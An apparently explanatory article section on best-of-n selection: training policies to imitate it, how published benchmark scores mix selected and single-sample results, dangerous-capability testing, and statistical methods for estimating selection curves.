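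Fine-tuning on the selected responses would reproduce best-of-n exactly if data were unlimited, but with realistic amounts it can fall well short of that. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the best of eight responses, it improved only marginally. Amini, Vieira and colleagues also got poor results this way in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), because the model moved too far from the original for the reward it gained.

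### Training on the best and worst responses

Fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring response discards the other n − 1. Gui and colleagues designed a method called BoNBoN that also uses the lowest-scoring one.

It relies on a property of best-of-n from the mathematics section. Selection multiplies the probability of a response by nuⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the policy's responses that it beats. The log of the ratio between the best response's probability and the worst one's therefore rises by (n − 1)(log u_best − log u_worst). The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so the average rise is

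$$\Delta_n = (n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right).$$

For n = 8 this is 18.15. A policy that imitates best-of-8 must make the ratio about 76 million times larger than it was, averaging on the log scale. BoNBoN trains toward that target by minimizing

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_b \mid x)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \Delta_n\right)^2\right],$$

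where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the original, and y_b and y_w are the best and worst responses. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner. Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005, which makes the two terms contribute about equally.

With the second term alone, the policy can reach the target by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. The lost probability shifts to other responses, and in practice much of it went to very long ones. The first term prevents this by keeping the best response likely. DPO and IPO, two standard methods of training on preference pairs, matched BoNBoN's win rate only with responses nearly twice the original length. Snorkel AI's training with PairRM also used DPO on the top and bottom responses.

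A larger n doesn't always make the pairs more useful. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze this for reward models trained on such pairs. At n = 8, the winner beats 89% of the policy's responses on average and the loser beats 11%. At n = 64, the figures are 98% and 2%. The larger n makes each comparison clearer, but very few pairs then show how to rank two middling responses. They recommend a large n when preference labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are plentiful or generating responses is the bottleneck.

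### Matching the whole distribution

Two further methods train the policy to reproduce the best-of-n distribution as a whole. Both measure the mismatch with the KL divergence, which depends on whose responses one averages over. Averaging over the best-of-n responses leads back to fine-tuning on winners. Averaging over the trained policy's own responses gives a different objective. If the policy practically never repeats a response, minimizing that divergence amounts to maximizing

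$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log u(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This is reinforcement learning with log u as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the original policy. A larger n weakens the penalty relative to the reward. Because of the logarithm, going from the bottom 1% to the bottom 2% raises the reward as much as going from the median to the top. The policy therefore learns mostly to avoid bad responses. Only the ranking of the responses matters, as in best-of-n.

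Amini and colleagues call their version variational best-of-n. Before training, they estimate u from about 200 samples of the original policy per prompt. After that, n appears only as a number in the objective, so raising it from 10 to 100 requires no more samples.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two divergences in equal parts. In a summarization test, training on this mixture reduced both, while training only on the winning responses produced responses that ranked lower by reward. The method also avoids choosing a large n in advance by repeating best-of-2 training. The best of two responses from a best-of-2 policy has the same distribution as the best of four from the original policy, so ten rounds of perfect best-of-2 training would give best-of-1,024.

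The practical algorithm, J-BOND, draws only three responses per prompt at each step. One comes from the policy in training and two come from an "anchor", a slowly moving average of the policy's past weights. J-BOND fine-tunes the policy on the better anchor response. It also gives the policy's own response a reward of −log 16 if that response scores below both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. The value 16 makes the average reward equal log u for a median response, where u = ½. Such a response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −¼ log 16 = log ½. Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related open models.

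### How much one sample keeps

The comparison column in the table shows how much of the best-of-n gain remained when the trained policy gave a single response. The SPPO figures come from Wu and colleagues. SPPO, introduced in the section on model-graded benchmarks, raises the probability of a sampled response if PairRM predicts it will win more than half its comparisons with the policy's own responses, and lowers it if PairRM predicts it will win less than half.

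| Method | Base model | Selector | n | Evaluator | Gain that one sample kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best | Pythia-2.8B | OpenAssistant reward model | 8 | the selector | very little |
| BoNBoN | Pythia-2.8B | OpenAssistant reward model | 8 | the selector | about 90% |
| Variational best-of-n | Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B reward model | 100 | 6.9B reward model | less than all, but more than other trained policies |
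| J-BOND | Gemma 2B and 7B | large reward model | repeated best-of-2 | the selector | compared with reinforcement learning only |
| SPPO, round 1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 16 | GPT-4 Turbo | about 1.4 times the gain |
| SPPO, round 3 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 16 | GPT-4 Turbo | about 2.1 times the gain |

The BoNBoN figure comes from its win rate of around 85% against the original policy. In theory, best-of-8 would win 88.9% and an untrained policy 50%, so training kept roughly 35 of the 38.9 percentage points that best-of-8 gains.

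Before SPPO training, choosing among 16 answers raised the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 17.1 to 22.5. Three rounds of SPPO training raised its single-sample score to 28.5. Training can go beyond best-of-16 because each round starts from an improved policy, while selection can only choose among the original policy's answers. *S-SPPO* (2026) builds on this method, still with PairRM as the labeler, and reports higher single-sample win rates than SPPO both with and without length control. Training on selected answers is therefore an effective way to raise benchmark scores.

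### The trained policy inherits the selector's mistakes

If training reproduced best-of-16 perfectly, each single response would come from the same distribution as the selected responses, with the same faults. Training would make the gain permanent by moving it into the weights, but a benchmark that shares the selector's errors would still overstate the gain by the same proportion.

Training the model on its selected answers also makes the reward model's influence harder to see. A leaderboard can label an entry "best-of-16", as AlpacaEval did, but after training, the model gets an ordinary single-sample score. Readers have to look up how the developer trained the model to learn that a reward model shaped that score.

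This weakness is clearest in BoNBoN's win rate, because the same reward model picked the training responses and judged the result. As with best-of-n itself, a high win rate measured this way is not evidence that the reward model is good. A model can also beat the original often and still give bad answers. In an example from Gui and colleagues, the trained model was asked whether the world is flat or round, and began by answering that it is "flat to a great extent".

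Amini and colleagues used a second, larger reward model as evaluator, which is an improvement, but both models were from the Pythia family and scored the same kind of Reddit summary. One of their example posts describes a couple who spend their evenings watching series and playing games. The best-of-100 summary added sex, which the post doesn't mention, and broke off mid-sentence. The evaluator gave it 7.14, compared with 5.83 for the original model's short and accurate summary. The trained policy did better than selection here, with an accurate summary that scored 7.39.

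Training can also amplify a bias more than selection can. Best-of-16 makes a response at most 16 times as likely as before, while repeated training has no such limit. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually leads to overoptimization, and their repeated best-of-2 rounds raise the effective n exponentially. Developers can't use the training reward to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after true quality has peaked.

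Meta used several evaluators to compare its Llama 2 chat models with ChatGPT. Its researchers expected their own reward model to favor their models, and the win rate was lower with GPT-4 as judge, though still above 60% for the latest version. When people judged the largest model against ChatGPT, it won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% if ties count as half. The prompts differed between the tests, and training also included reinforcement learning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rejection sampling. They show that a measured improvement can shrink considerably when the evaluator is less closely related to the training.

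Meta's researchers, however, had not seen their reward model diverge from human preferences. They also tracked progress with a more general reward model trained on open datasets. They suggest that updating the models in rounds may have helped prevent this divergence. Between rounds, they collected new human comparisons of the latest model's responses, so the reward model could learn about the kinds of response that training had made common. A developer who trains for many rounds against one fixed selector, such as PairRM, doesn't have the protection of these updates.

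### Less variety for later selection

Reranking adds less after the policy has been trained on its selected answers, even if the training works perfectly. If one response from the trained policy matches the best of 16 from the original policy, the best of 16 trained responses matches the best of 256 original ones. In the Gaussian model with a perfect selector, the first selection raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations and the second by only 1.06. With an imperfect selector, reranking can also go past the point where true quality peaks. If that peak is at n = 64 for the original policy, reranking just 16 responses from the trained policy with the same reward model exceeds it, since this is equivalent to n = 256.

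Training can also stop the model from using approaches that some problems need. Suppose one approach solves 60% of problems and another solves the remaining 40%. A model that picks between them at random scores 50% with one sample, but almost 100% with 16 samples and a perfect selector. If training makes it always use the first approach, its single-sample score rises to 60%, but its score with 16 samples and a perfect selector falls to 60%.

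Measurements suggest that further training can lower a model's success rate over many samples, though the effects are mostly small. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemma 2B on programming problems with standard reinforcement learning. Its pass@16 on HumanEval fell from 61.6% to 59.8%, a drop of three tasks out of 164. Standard reinforcement learning also slightly lowered pass@32 on the MATH competition problems. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) found a similar decline in pass@100 when they kept fine-tuning on the same problems.

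*Llama 2* gives indirect evidence that training with human feedback makes a model's responses more alike. After this training, the temperature that produced the highest reward among 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3, and the researchers had to readjust it as training went on. One likely reason is that the model needed more randomness to produce useful variety.

Wu and colleagues' AlpacaEval scores don't settle whether training reduces the gain from best-of-16. Over three rounds, the gain shrank from 5.4 points to 3.6 with length adjustment but rose slightly without it. These changes are small enough that they could be noise. Reranking clearly still helped after training, at least as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

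### Training a policy for best-of-n

If a developer knows that a selector will choose among the responses, the best policy to train may not be the one with the best single response. Chow and colleagues therefore include the selection step in the training objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathrm{BoN}(\pi, r, n)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

Here r is the selector's score and R is the true reward, such as whether the final answer is right. The policy generates n responses, the selector picks one, and training rewards the policy based on whether that response is correct.

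With a perfect selector and a right-or-wrong task, the objective becomes pass@n. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)³². Raising p from 1% to 5% lifts that chance from 28% to 81%, while raising p from 50% to 60% barely changes it. The training therefore concentrates on hard problems that the policy rarely solves, and lets it keep trying different approaches on the others.

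The main experiments used Gemma 2B on MATH, with an answer key as the evaluator. Training with n = 32 and a learned verifier as the selector raised the selected score from 26.8% to 30.8%. The single-sample score also rose, from 22% to 26%, even though it was not part of the training objective. One sample from the trained policy was then almost as accurate as the answer selected from 32 samples of the original policy. In this case, training did not reduce the gain from selection, which was 4.8 points both before and after.

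Training with the answer key as the selector raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, but when the learned verifier chose the answers, the score improved by substantially less than the 4 points above. The policy produced more correct answers that the verifier failed to pick. Training with the learned verifier barely changed pass@32, and seems to have taught the policy to write responses from which that particular verifier chooses well. The score after selection therefore depends on both the policy and the verifier, and replacing the verifier could lose part of the improvement.

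A developer could accept a lower single-sample score to get a higher score after selection, as with the policy that alternates between two approaches. This is sensible if every user will run the selector, but anyone who downloads the policy alone gets a worse model.

### What would count as a better policy

To show that the policy itself has improved, a developer has to compare single responses from before and after training, using an evaluator unrelated to the selector. The selector can also influence which trained version the developer releases. *S-SPPO*, for example, chooses among versions by their PairRM win rates, so a high PairRM score for the chosen version would not be evidence of quality.

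Training often makes a policy's responses less random. Lowering the temperature does the same without any training, and can raise a score considerably, as it did in Song and colleagues' HumanEval test. A fair comparison therefore uses each policy's best temperature.

Chow and colleagues' rise from 22% to 26% comes close to meeting this standard, because they graded single responses to test problems against an answer key. But they sampled at temperature 1.0, so some of the rise may have come from the model's responses becoming less random. Their training also rewarded correct answers directly, so the verifier's choices were not the only source of improvement.

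For open-ended answers, the closest evidence with human raters comes from Nakano and colleagues' study of a web-browsing model. The study tested reinforcement learning against a reward model rather than training on selected answers, and its raters weren't fully independent of the selector. Single responses from the trained policy achieved about 44% of the gain in human preference, measured from 50%, that best-of-64 achieved with the same reward model.

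## Scores that developers publish

Most readers encounter best-of-n in product announcements rather than research papers. The headline score in an announcement can come from one response per question, an average over repeated runs, or selection among many samples. Developers often say which only in a footnote.

### OpenAI's figures for o1

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad.

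| Method | Samples per problem | Score | Problems solved out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 1 | 74% | 11.1 |
| Majority vote | 64 | 83% | 12.5 |
| Reranking with a learned scoring function | 1,000 | 93% | 13.9 |

Choosing the most common answer among 64 samples adds nine points without a second model. Using a scoring function to choose among 1,000 samples adds another ten, but this changes both the number of samples and the selection method. OpenAI didn't report results for a vote over 1,000 samples or a reranking of 64. On most problems, the most common answer among 64 samples would probably still be the most common among 1,000, so the scoring function likely accounts for most of the ten points.

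The exam is also short. The AIME has two versions a year with 15 problems each, so if OpenAI used both, ten percentage points amount to three problems. The 93% score, or 13.9 out of 15, would then be 27.8 out of 30. Since that isn't a whole number, the score is probably an average over several repetitions, which OpenAI doesn't describe.

OpenAI's announcement also leaves out the scoring function's size and training data, the temperature, the cost and the oracle score. Without the oracle score, readers can't calculate recovery exactly, but it was at least about 70%, because reranking added 19 points to the single-sample score and a perfect selector could have added at most 26.

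OpenAI's announcement opens by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the US on this exam. OpenAI explains further down that this rank is based on the score of 13.9, which o1 achieved with a scoring function and 1,000 attempts per problem. A reader who stops at the opening could easily mistake the rank for the model's own result, as could also happen with Snorkel AI's blog post.

The gain on AIME is a poor predictor of gains on other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a vote over 64 samples raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions in that set, voting lowered the score from 69.2% to 68.4%.

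OpenAI's programming result better isolates the effect of selection. A version of o1 with further training in programming competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 using the public test cases, model-written test cases, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points. Submitting 50 candidates at random would have scored 156 on average, so selection added 57 points.

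The score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold, with no selector and 10,000 submissions per problem, which is more than any contestant gets. This is closer to an oracle score, because the contest's grader finds the best program.

### Anthropic's paired scores

In 2025, Anthropic published scores for several models both with and without selection among sampled answers. Its *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA with a learned scoring model, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, and "the equivalent compute of 256 independent samples". The charts also show majority vote and pass@n over a range of n, so readers can see how far the scoring model falls short of perfect selection. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) cautions that the pass@n line is not an actual evaluation result.

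The trade publication R&D World lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's AIME 2024 score as "61.3%/80.0%", where the second figure includes selection. Anthropic stated that parallel sampling wasn't available in the released model, so customers could not get the higher scores just by using the product.

News coverage soon compared scores obtained by different methods. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* compares Claude's 84.8% on GPQA Diamond with 84.6% for a test version of xAI's Grok 3, which used a majority vote over 64 attempts, and with 79.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. The article labels each method, but the comparison doesn't show which model is better. With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points or more, so the 0.2-point lead over Grok is too small to be meaningful. The five-point lead over o3-mini could come entirely from selection.

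#### Coding scores

For coding, Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people checked for clarity. The model writes a patch for an existing program, and hidden tests check whether the patch works. The Claude 4 figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, the Sonnet 4.5 figures from its announcement of that model, and the Claude 3.7 figures from Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*. The last column is calculated from the others.

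| Model | Without selection | With selection | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 | 21% |

For Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic describes a three-step selection process. The system samples several attempts in parallel, then discards patches that break the visible regression tests, which are the project's existing tests that check whether features still work. An internal scoring model then picks the best remaining attempt. Anthropic says the method uses no hidden tests, but it doesn't report n or give details of the scoring model. It also doesn't report how much of the gain comes from discarding broken patches and how much comes from the scoring model. Users could run the visible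 tests themselves, but they don't have access to the scoring model.

The Claude 3.7 figures cover only 489 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such exclusions as fairly common, typically because some problems don't run reliably on a developer's computers. Counting the 11 missing problems as failures would lower the two scores to about 62.3% and 68.8%.

Comparing one model's score with selection to another's without it can reverse their ranking. Sonnet 4 with selection scores three points higher than its successor, Sonnet 4.5, without it. When both are scored the same way, Sonnet 4.5 leads by 4.5 points without selection and by 1.8 with it. The prompts also differed. Anthropic told Sonnet 4.5 to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first.

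Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, claims it's the world's best coding model* reported that the model "scored a state-of-the-art 82%" without mentioning selection in that sentence. R&D World explained the selection method and called 77.2% the more conservative baseline.

### Selection in coding agents

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent, a system that works through a task in many steps by reading files, editing them and running programs. In *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, Wang (2025) reports that OpenHands scored 60.6% on SWE-Bench Verified with one attempt per problem and 66.4% when a trained critic chose among five attempts.

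Wang's team built the critic from Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They had an agent attempt software tasks and ran unit tests on each finished solution. A run that passed every test received a reward of 1, and any other run received 0. They then passed the reward backward through the run, multiplying it by 0.99 at each step:

$$r_t = 0.99\, r_{t+1}.$$

In a successful run of 100 actions, the first action therefore gets a label of about 0.37. The critic learned to predict these labels. Choosing among finished solutions doesn't require a prediction for every step, but Wang hopes to use those predictions later to guide the agent while it works.

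According to Wang, the trained critic worked better than prompting an existing model to rank the solutions, as other teams had done. Wang also expects it to generalize better to everyday programming, but the announcement doesn't include a test of that. OpenHands released the critic publicly, so other developers can run the same selection.

#### Selection or a longer attempt

An agent can also spend extra computation on a single attempt, for instance by testing and revising its patch. *SWE-Master* (2026) measures the effect of this separately from that of selection. One experiment raises the limit on an agent's turns from 25 to 150, and another runs several attempts and has a verifier choose one. If the two were reported together as "test-time compute", readers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from refinement and how much from selection.

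*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the best of n samples with a single sample using Elo ratings, a chess system that converts win rates into points. A lead of D points means winning odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. In the mathematics section, the best of n independent samples beat a single one with probability n/(n + 1), or odds of n to 1, so its lead is 400 log₁₀ n points. Taking ten times as many samples therefore adds 400 points.

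The paper measured four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Longer sessions kept improving the solutions, but with diminishing returns. Extending a session is a better use of computation than starting new ones until the gain falls below 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, after which new sessions are better.

The 400-point line depends on being able to identify the best attempt. With the imperfect selector in the Gaussian example, the attempt chosen from 16 wins 74% of comparisons on true quality, a lead of about 180 points. With a perfect selector, the lead would be 480 points. An agent with a weak selector should therefore keep working on one attempt for longer.

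#### What a passing patch is worth

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, hired four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches written by models. The maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests (METR, 2026). This matters for selection because the OpenHands critic was trained on test results and SWE-bench also grades with tests, so both are likely to overrate a patch that passes the tests but that a maintainer would reject.

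SWE-bench Verified has since stopped being a useful measure of the best models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI concluded this in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Scores are also now so high that selection can add little to them. Agentpedia lists Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 95.0%.

### Headline scores in 2026

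The 95.0% for Fable 5 is an average over five trials. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* describes the 81.42% for Claude Opus 4.6 as an average over 25 trials with a modified prompt. These averages are single-sample scores, because each attempt counts equally. Repeating the trials makes the estimate more precise but does not raise the expected score, as selection does.

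Even without best-of-n selection, a published score can reflect more than the underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Agentpedia notes that Fable 5's scores reflect its safeguards, including cases where the system falls back on another model. In June, the safeguards made little difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Mythos 5 scored 95.5%.

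OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with other models on score and cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. OpenAI noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. If the relative cost covers every attempt, readers can judge whether the extra points were worth paying for, but they can't tell from it alone whether a score came from one attempt, an average or selection among several attempts.

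### Is a selected score a measure of the model?

One view is that a score obtained through best-of-n selection describes a system and shouldn't be listed beside single-sample scores. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the way Anthropic's Claude 4 announcement presents its scores "arguably misleading", because some of them come from a version that users can't access. SWE-bench deals with the problem by keeping two leaderboards. The full one accepts any system, including those that make several attempts and review them, while "Bash Only" is meant to compare the language models themselves.

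The opposing view is that a model's capability is whatever people can get from it with a stated amount of compute. The best argument for this view is that "one sample" isn't a fixed amount of work. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximal compute setting unless it stated otherwise, so o1 did a lot of thinking even for its one-sample score of 74% on AIME. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7's accuracy in mathematics rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. If a developer may use 50,000 tokens on one chain of thought, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be allowed to use 10,000 on each of five chains.

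Some products may also include selection. Interconnects reported in 2025 that o1 Pro apparently searched over parallel responses, and that OpenAI employees had described o3 as using a learned verifier, at least for coding. If a product uses selection, the score measured with selection is closer to what a customer gets.

A model's score with selection can also indicate how well later models will score without it. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4 in May 2025, selection raised its score by 7.5 points, from 72.7% to 80.2%. By Keenable's figures, Claude models released over the next nine months raised the score without selection by 8.7 points. Sonnet 4's score with selection was therefore the better guide to what software agents would soon do.

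The cost-based view is right that sample count is an arbitrary limit, but stating the cost isn't enough if nobody outside the company can use the selector. Longer thinking happens inside the model a customer buys, whereas Anthropic's scoring model was internal, so a customer willing to pay for extra samples still couldn't reproduce the 82.0%. There is a stronger case for treating OpenHands' 66.4% as an available capability, because its critic is public. Neither view justifies ranking a selected score against a single-sample score without giving the cost of each.

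#### Plotting scores against cost

Developers can avoid choosing a single n by plotting score against cost, though this can also change how models compare. If GPT-6.2 Astra costs 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2, a developer could run Astra 20 times for the price of one Fable run and select the best attempt. A comparison at equal cost would then include selection for Astra but not for Fable.

Best-of-n can cost less than n times as much as a single response if the responses share a cached prompt. Newsroom America lists Astra's prices per million tokens as $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. At those prices, one 2,000-token answer to a 100,000-token prompt costs $0.88. Sixteen answers cost about $2.68 if the last 15 reuse the cached prompt, which is about three times as much, before adding the cost of the selector. For a short question with a long chain of thought, most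 of the cost is output, so the ratio is close to 16.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Astra's input and output tokens cost 20% less than its predecessor's. If developers report token counts alongside dollar costs, readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether models could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack. A single-sample score can understate this risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt at any of 20 harmful tasks, and the attempts are independent. An evaluator who tries every task once has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries each task 100 times would succeed at about 13 of them on average.

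How much the extra attempts help depends on how well the attacker can recognize success. An attacker can run a program meant to break into a computer and see whether it works, which makes the attacker a nearly perfect selector, so the oracle score is the relevant one. Someone choosing among 100 sets of instructions that are hard to test is a much weaker selector. The oracle score then overstates the danger, and an evaluator would have to estimate the selected score using a selector an attacker could plausibly have.

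The computation budget for such a test is hard to set. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some models now keep improving with far more computation per task than they used in training, which he calls compute extrapolation. He thinks this makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder. He defines N as the budget per task for which tasks using no more than N account for 99% of the training computation. If performance keeps rising until 20N and then stops, the model's ceiling is 20.

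He also measures how well the trend from below N continues above it. If that trend predicts a rise from 60% to 80% at ten times N but the model reaches only 70%, the model has achieved half the predicted improvement, so the slope is 0.5.

Tillman mainly discusses methods that a model learns in training, such as longer chains of thought or teams of agents, and treats voting as external. He thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. Best-of-n has raised scores for much longer. An attacker can combine the two by making longer attempts and more of them. A safety test at one modest budget doesn't show where either kind of improvement stops.

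### What a complete report contains

A best-of-n result needs enough detail for a reader to separate the policy from the selector. An invented entry might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy and temperature | Model X at 0.8 |
| Number of samples | 16 |
| Selector | 8-billion-parameter reward model |
| Selector's training data | 200,000 comparisons labeled by model Y |
| Evaluator | answer key |
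| Cost per question, including selection | $0.05 for one sample, $0.90 for 16 |
| Single-sample score | 60% |
| Majority vote | 69% |
| Selected score | 72% |
| Oracle score | 90% |

A reader can calculate from these figures that the selector recovered 40% of the possible gain, that it beat a simple vote by only three points, and that the whole system uses 18 times as much compute as one sample. If the evaluator were model Y instead of an answer key, the reader could tell from the selector's training data that the two might share biases. A fair baseline also includes a single response at the policy's best temperature, as the HumanEval results showed.

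### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

Reporting scores for many values of n doesn't require a separate experiment for each. As the first section showed, one pool of K scored and graded responses per question is enough to estimate the result for every n up to K. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives an exact formula, which it uses for image generation but which works for any responses. After sorting the pool from the highest selector score to the lowest, the expected accuracy is

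$$\text{selected score}(n) = \sum_{j=1}^{K-n+1} \frac{\binom{K-j}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\, e_j,$$

where e_j is 1 if the response at rank j is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The fraction is the probability that a random subset of n contains the response at rank j and none ranked above it. When responses tie, each gets the average grade of its tied group, which has the same effect as breaking ties at random.

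In the "17 × 24" example from the first section, the four responses, from highest reward to lowest, are wrong, right, right and wrong. For n = 2, the formula gives them weights of 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, so the selected score is 50%. For n = 3, the weights are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, so the score is 25%. If the evaluator, rather than the selector, ranks the responses, the formula gives the usual estimate of pass@n.

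The estimate becomes less reliable as n approaches the pool size K. The top-ranked response has a weight of n/K, so at n = K the result depends on a single response per question. A developer who wants to report n = 64 would do better with a pool of several hundred responses per question. All points on the curve are computed from the same samples, so a smooth curve isn't evidence that the scores are precise.

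The same pool can be used for a simple check for overoptimization. *Whether or Where?* proves that every turn in the estimated curve must match a turn in the average grade by selector rank. If the average grade never falls as rank rises, the curve can't fall at any n up to K. If the top few ranks have worse grades than those just below them, drawing more samples may eventually lower the average grade of the selected answer.

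#### When grades are scarce

Grading every response in a pool is easy with an answer key but expensive with human graders. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the curve from one graded response per question. The other responses need only selector scores.

This method weights each grade by nuⁿ⁻¹, the factor from the mathematics section, and averages the results. Here u is the share of the policy's responses that have a lower reward-model score than the graded one, and a developer can estimate it from the ungraded pool. At n = 8, a graded response that scores higher than 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8, while a median response has a weight of 0.06. At larger n, almost all the weight falls on a few graded responses, so the estimate becomes very noisy.

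To reduce the noise, Schweisthal and colleagues add a model that predicts the grades. For each question they calculate

$$\hat v_n + w_n\,(y-\hat\mu),$$

where v̂ₙ is the average predicted grade of the response that best-of-n would pick from the pool, wₙ is the weight of the graded response, y is its actual grade and μ̂ is its predicted grade. The score is the average over all questions. If the predictions are poor, the second term corrects them on average. If they are good, that term is small and the estimate is more precise. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust.

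In a simulation with deliberately wrong predictions, using the predictions alone gave an error of 0.049 at n = 8 and 0.369 at n = 256, while the corrected estimates had an average error of at most 0.003. However, the corrected method's 95% confidence interval widened from 0.052 to 0.455, which is too wide to be much use. On GSM8K, with three policies and two reward models, the intervals from weighting alone at n = 256 were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the corrected ones.

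The estimates can also guide the choice of n. HedgeTune, the procedure of Khalaf and colleagues, requires a true score for every sampled response and provides no measure of uncertainty. Schweisthal and colleagues instead calculate a lower confidence limit on the improvement over a single sample for each candidate n. They choose the n with the highest limit, or use a single sample if no limit is above zero. They adjust the limits for comparing several values of n, since otherwise one could look best by chance. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and OASST as the selector, this rule chose a harmful n less often than choosing the n with the highest estimate did. The rule's guarantee against doing worse than a single sample is approximate, and becomes more accurate with more graded questions.
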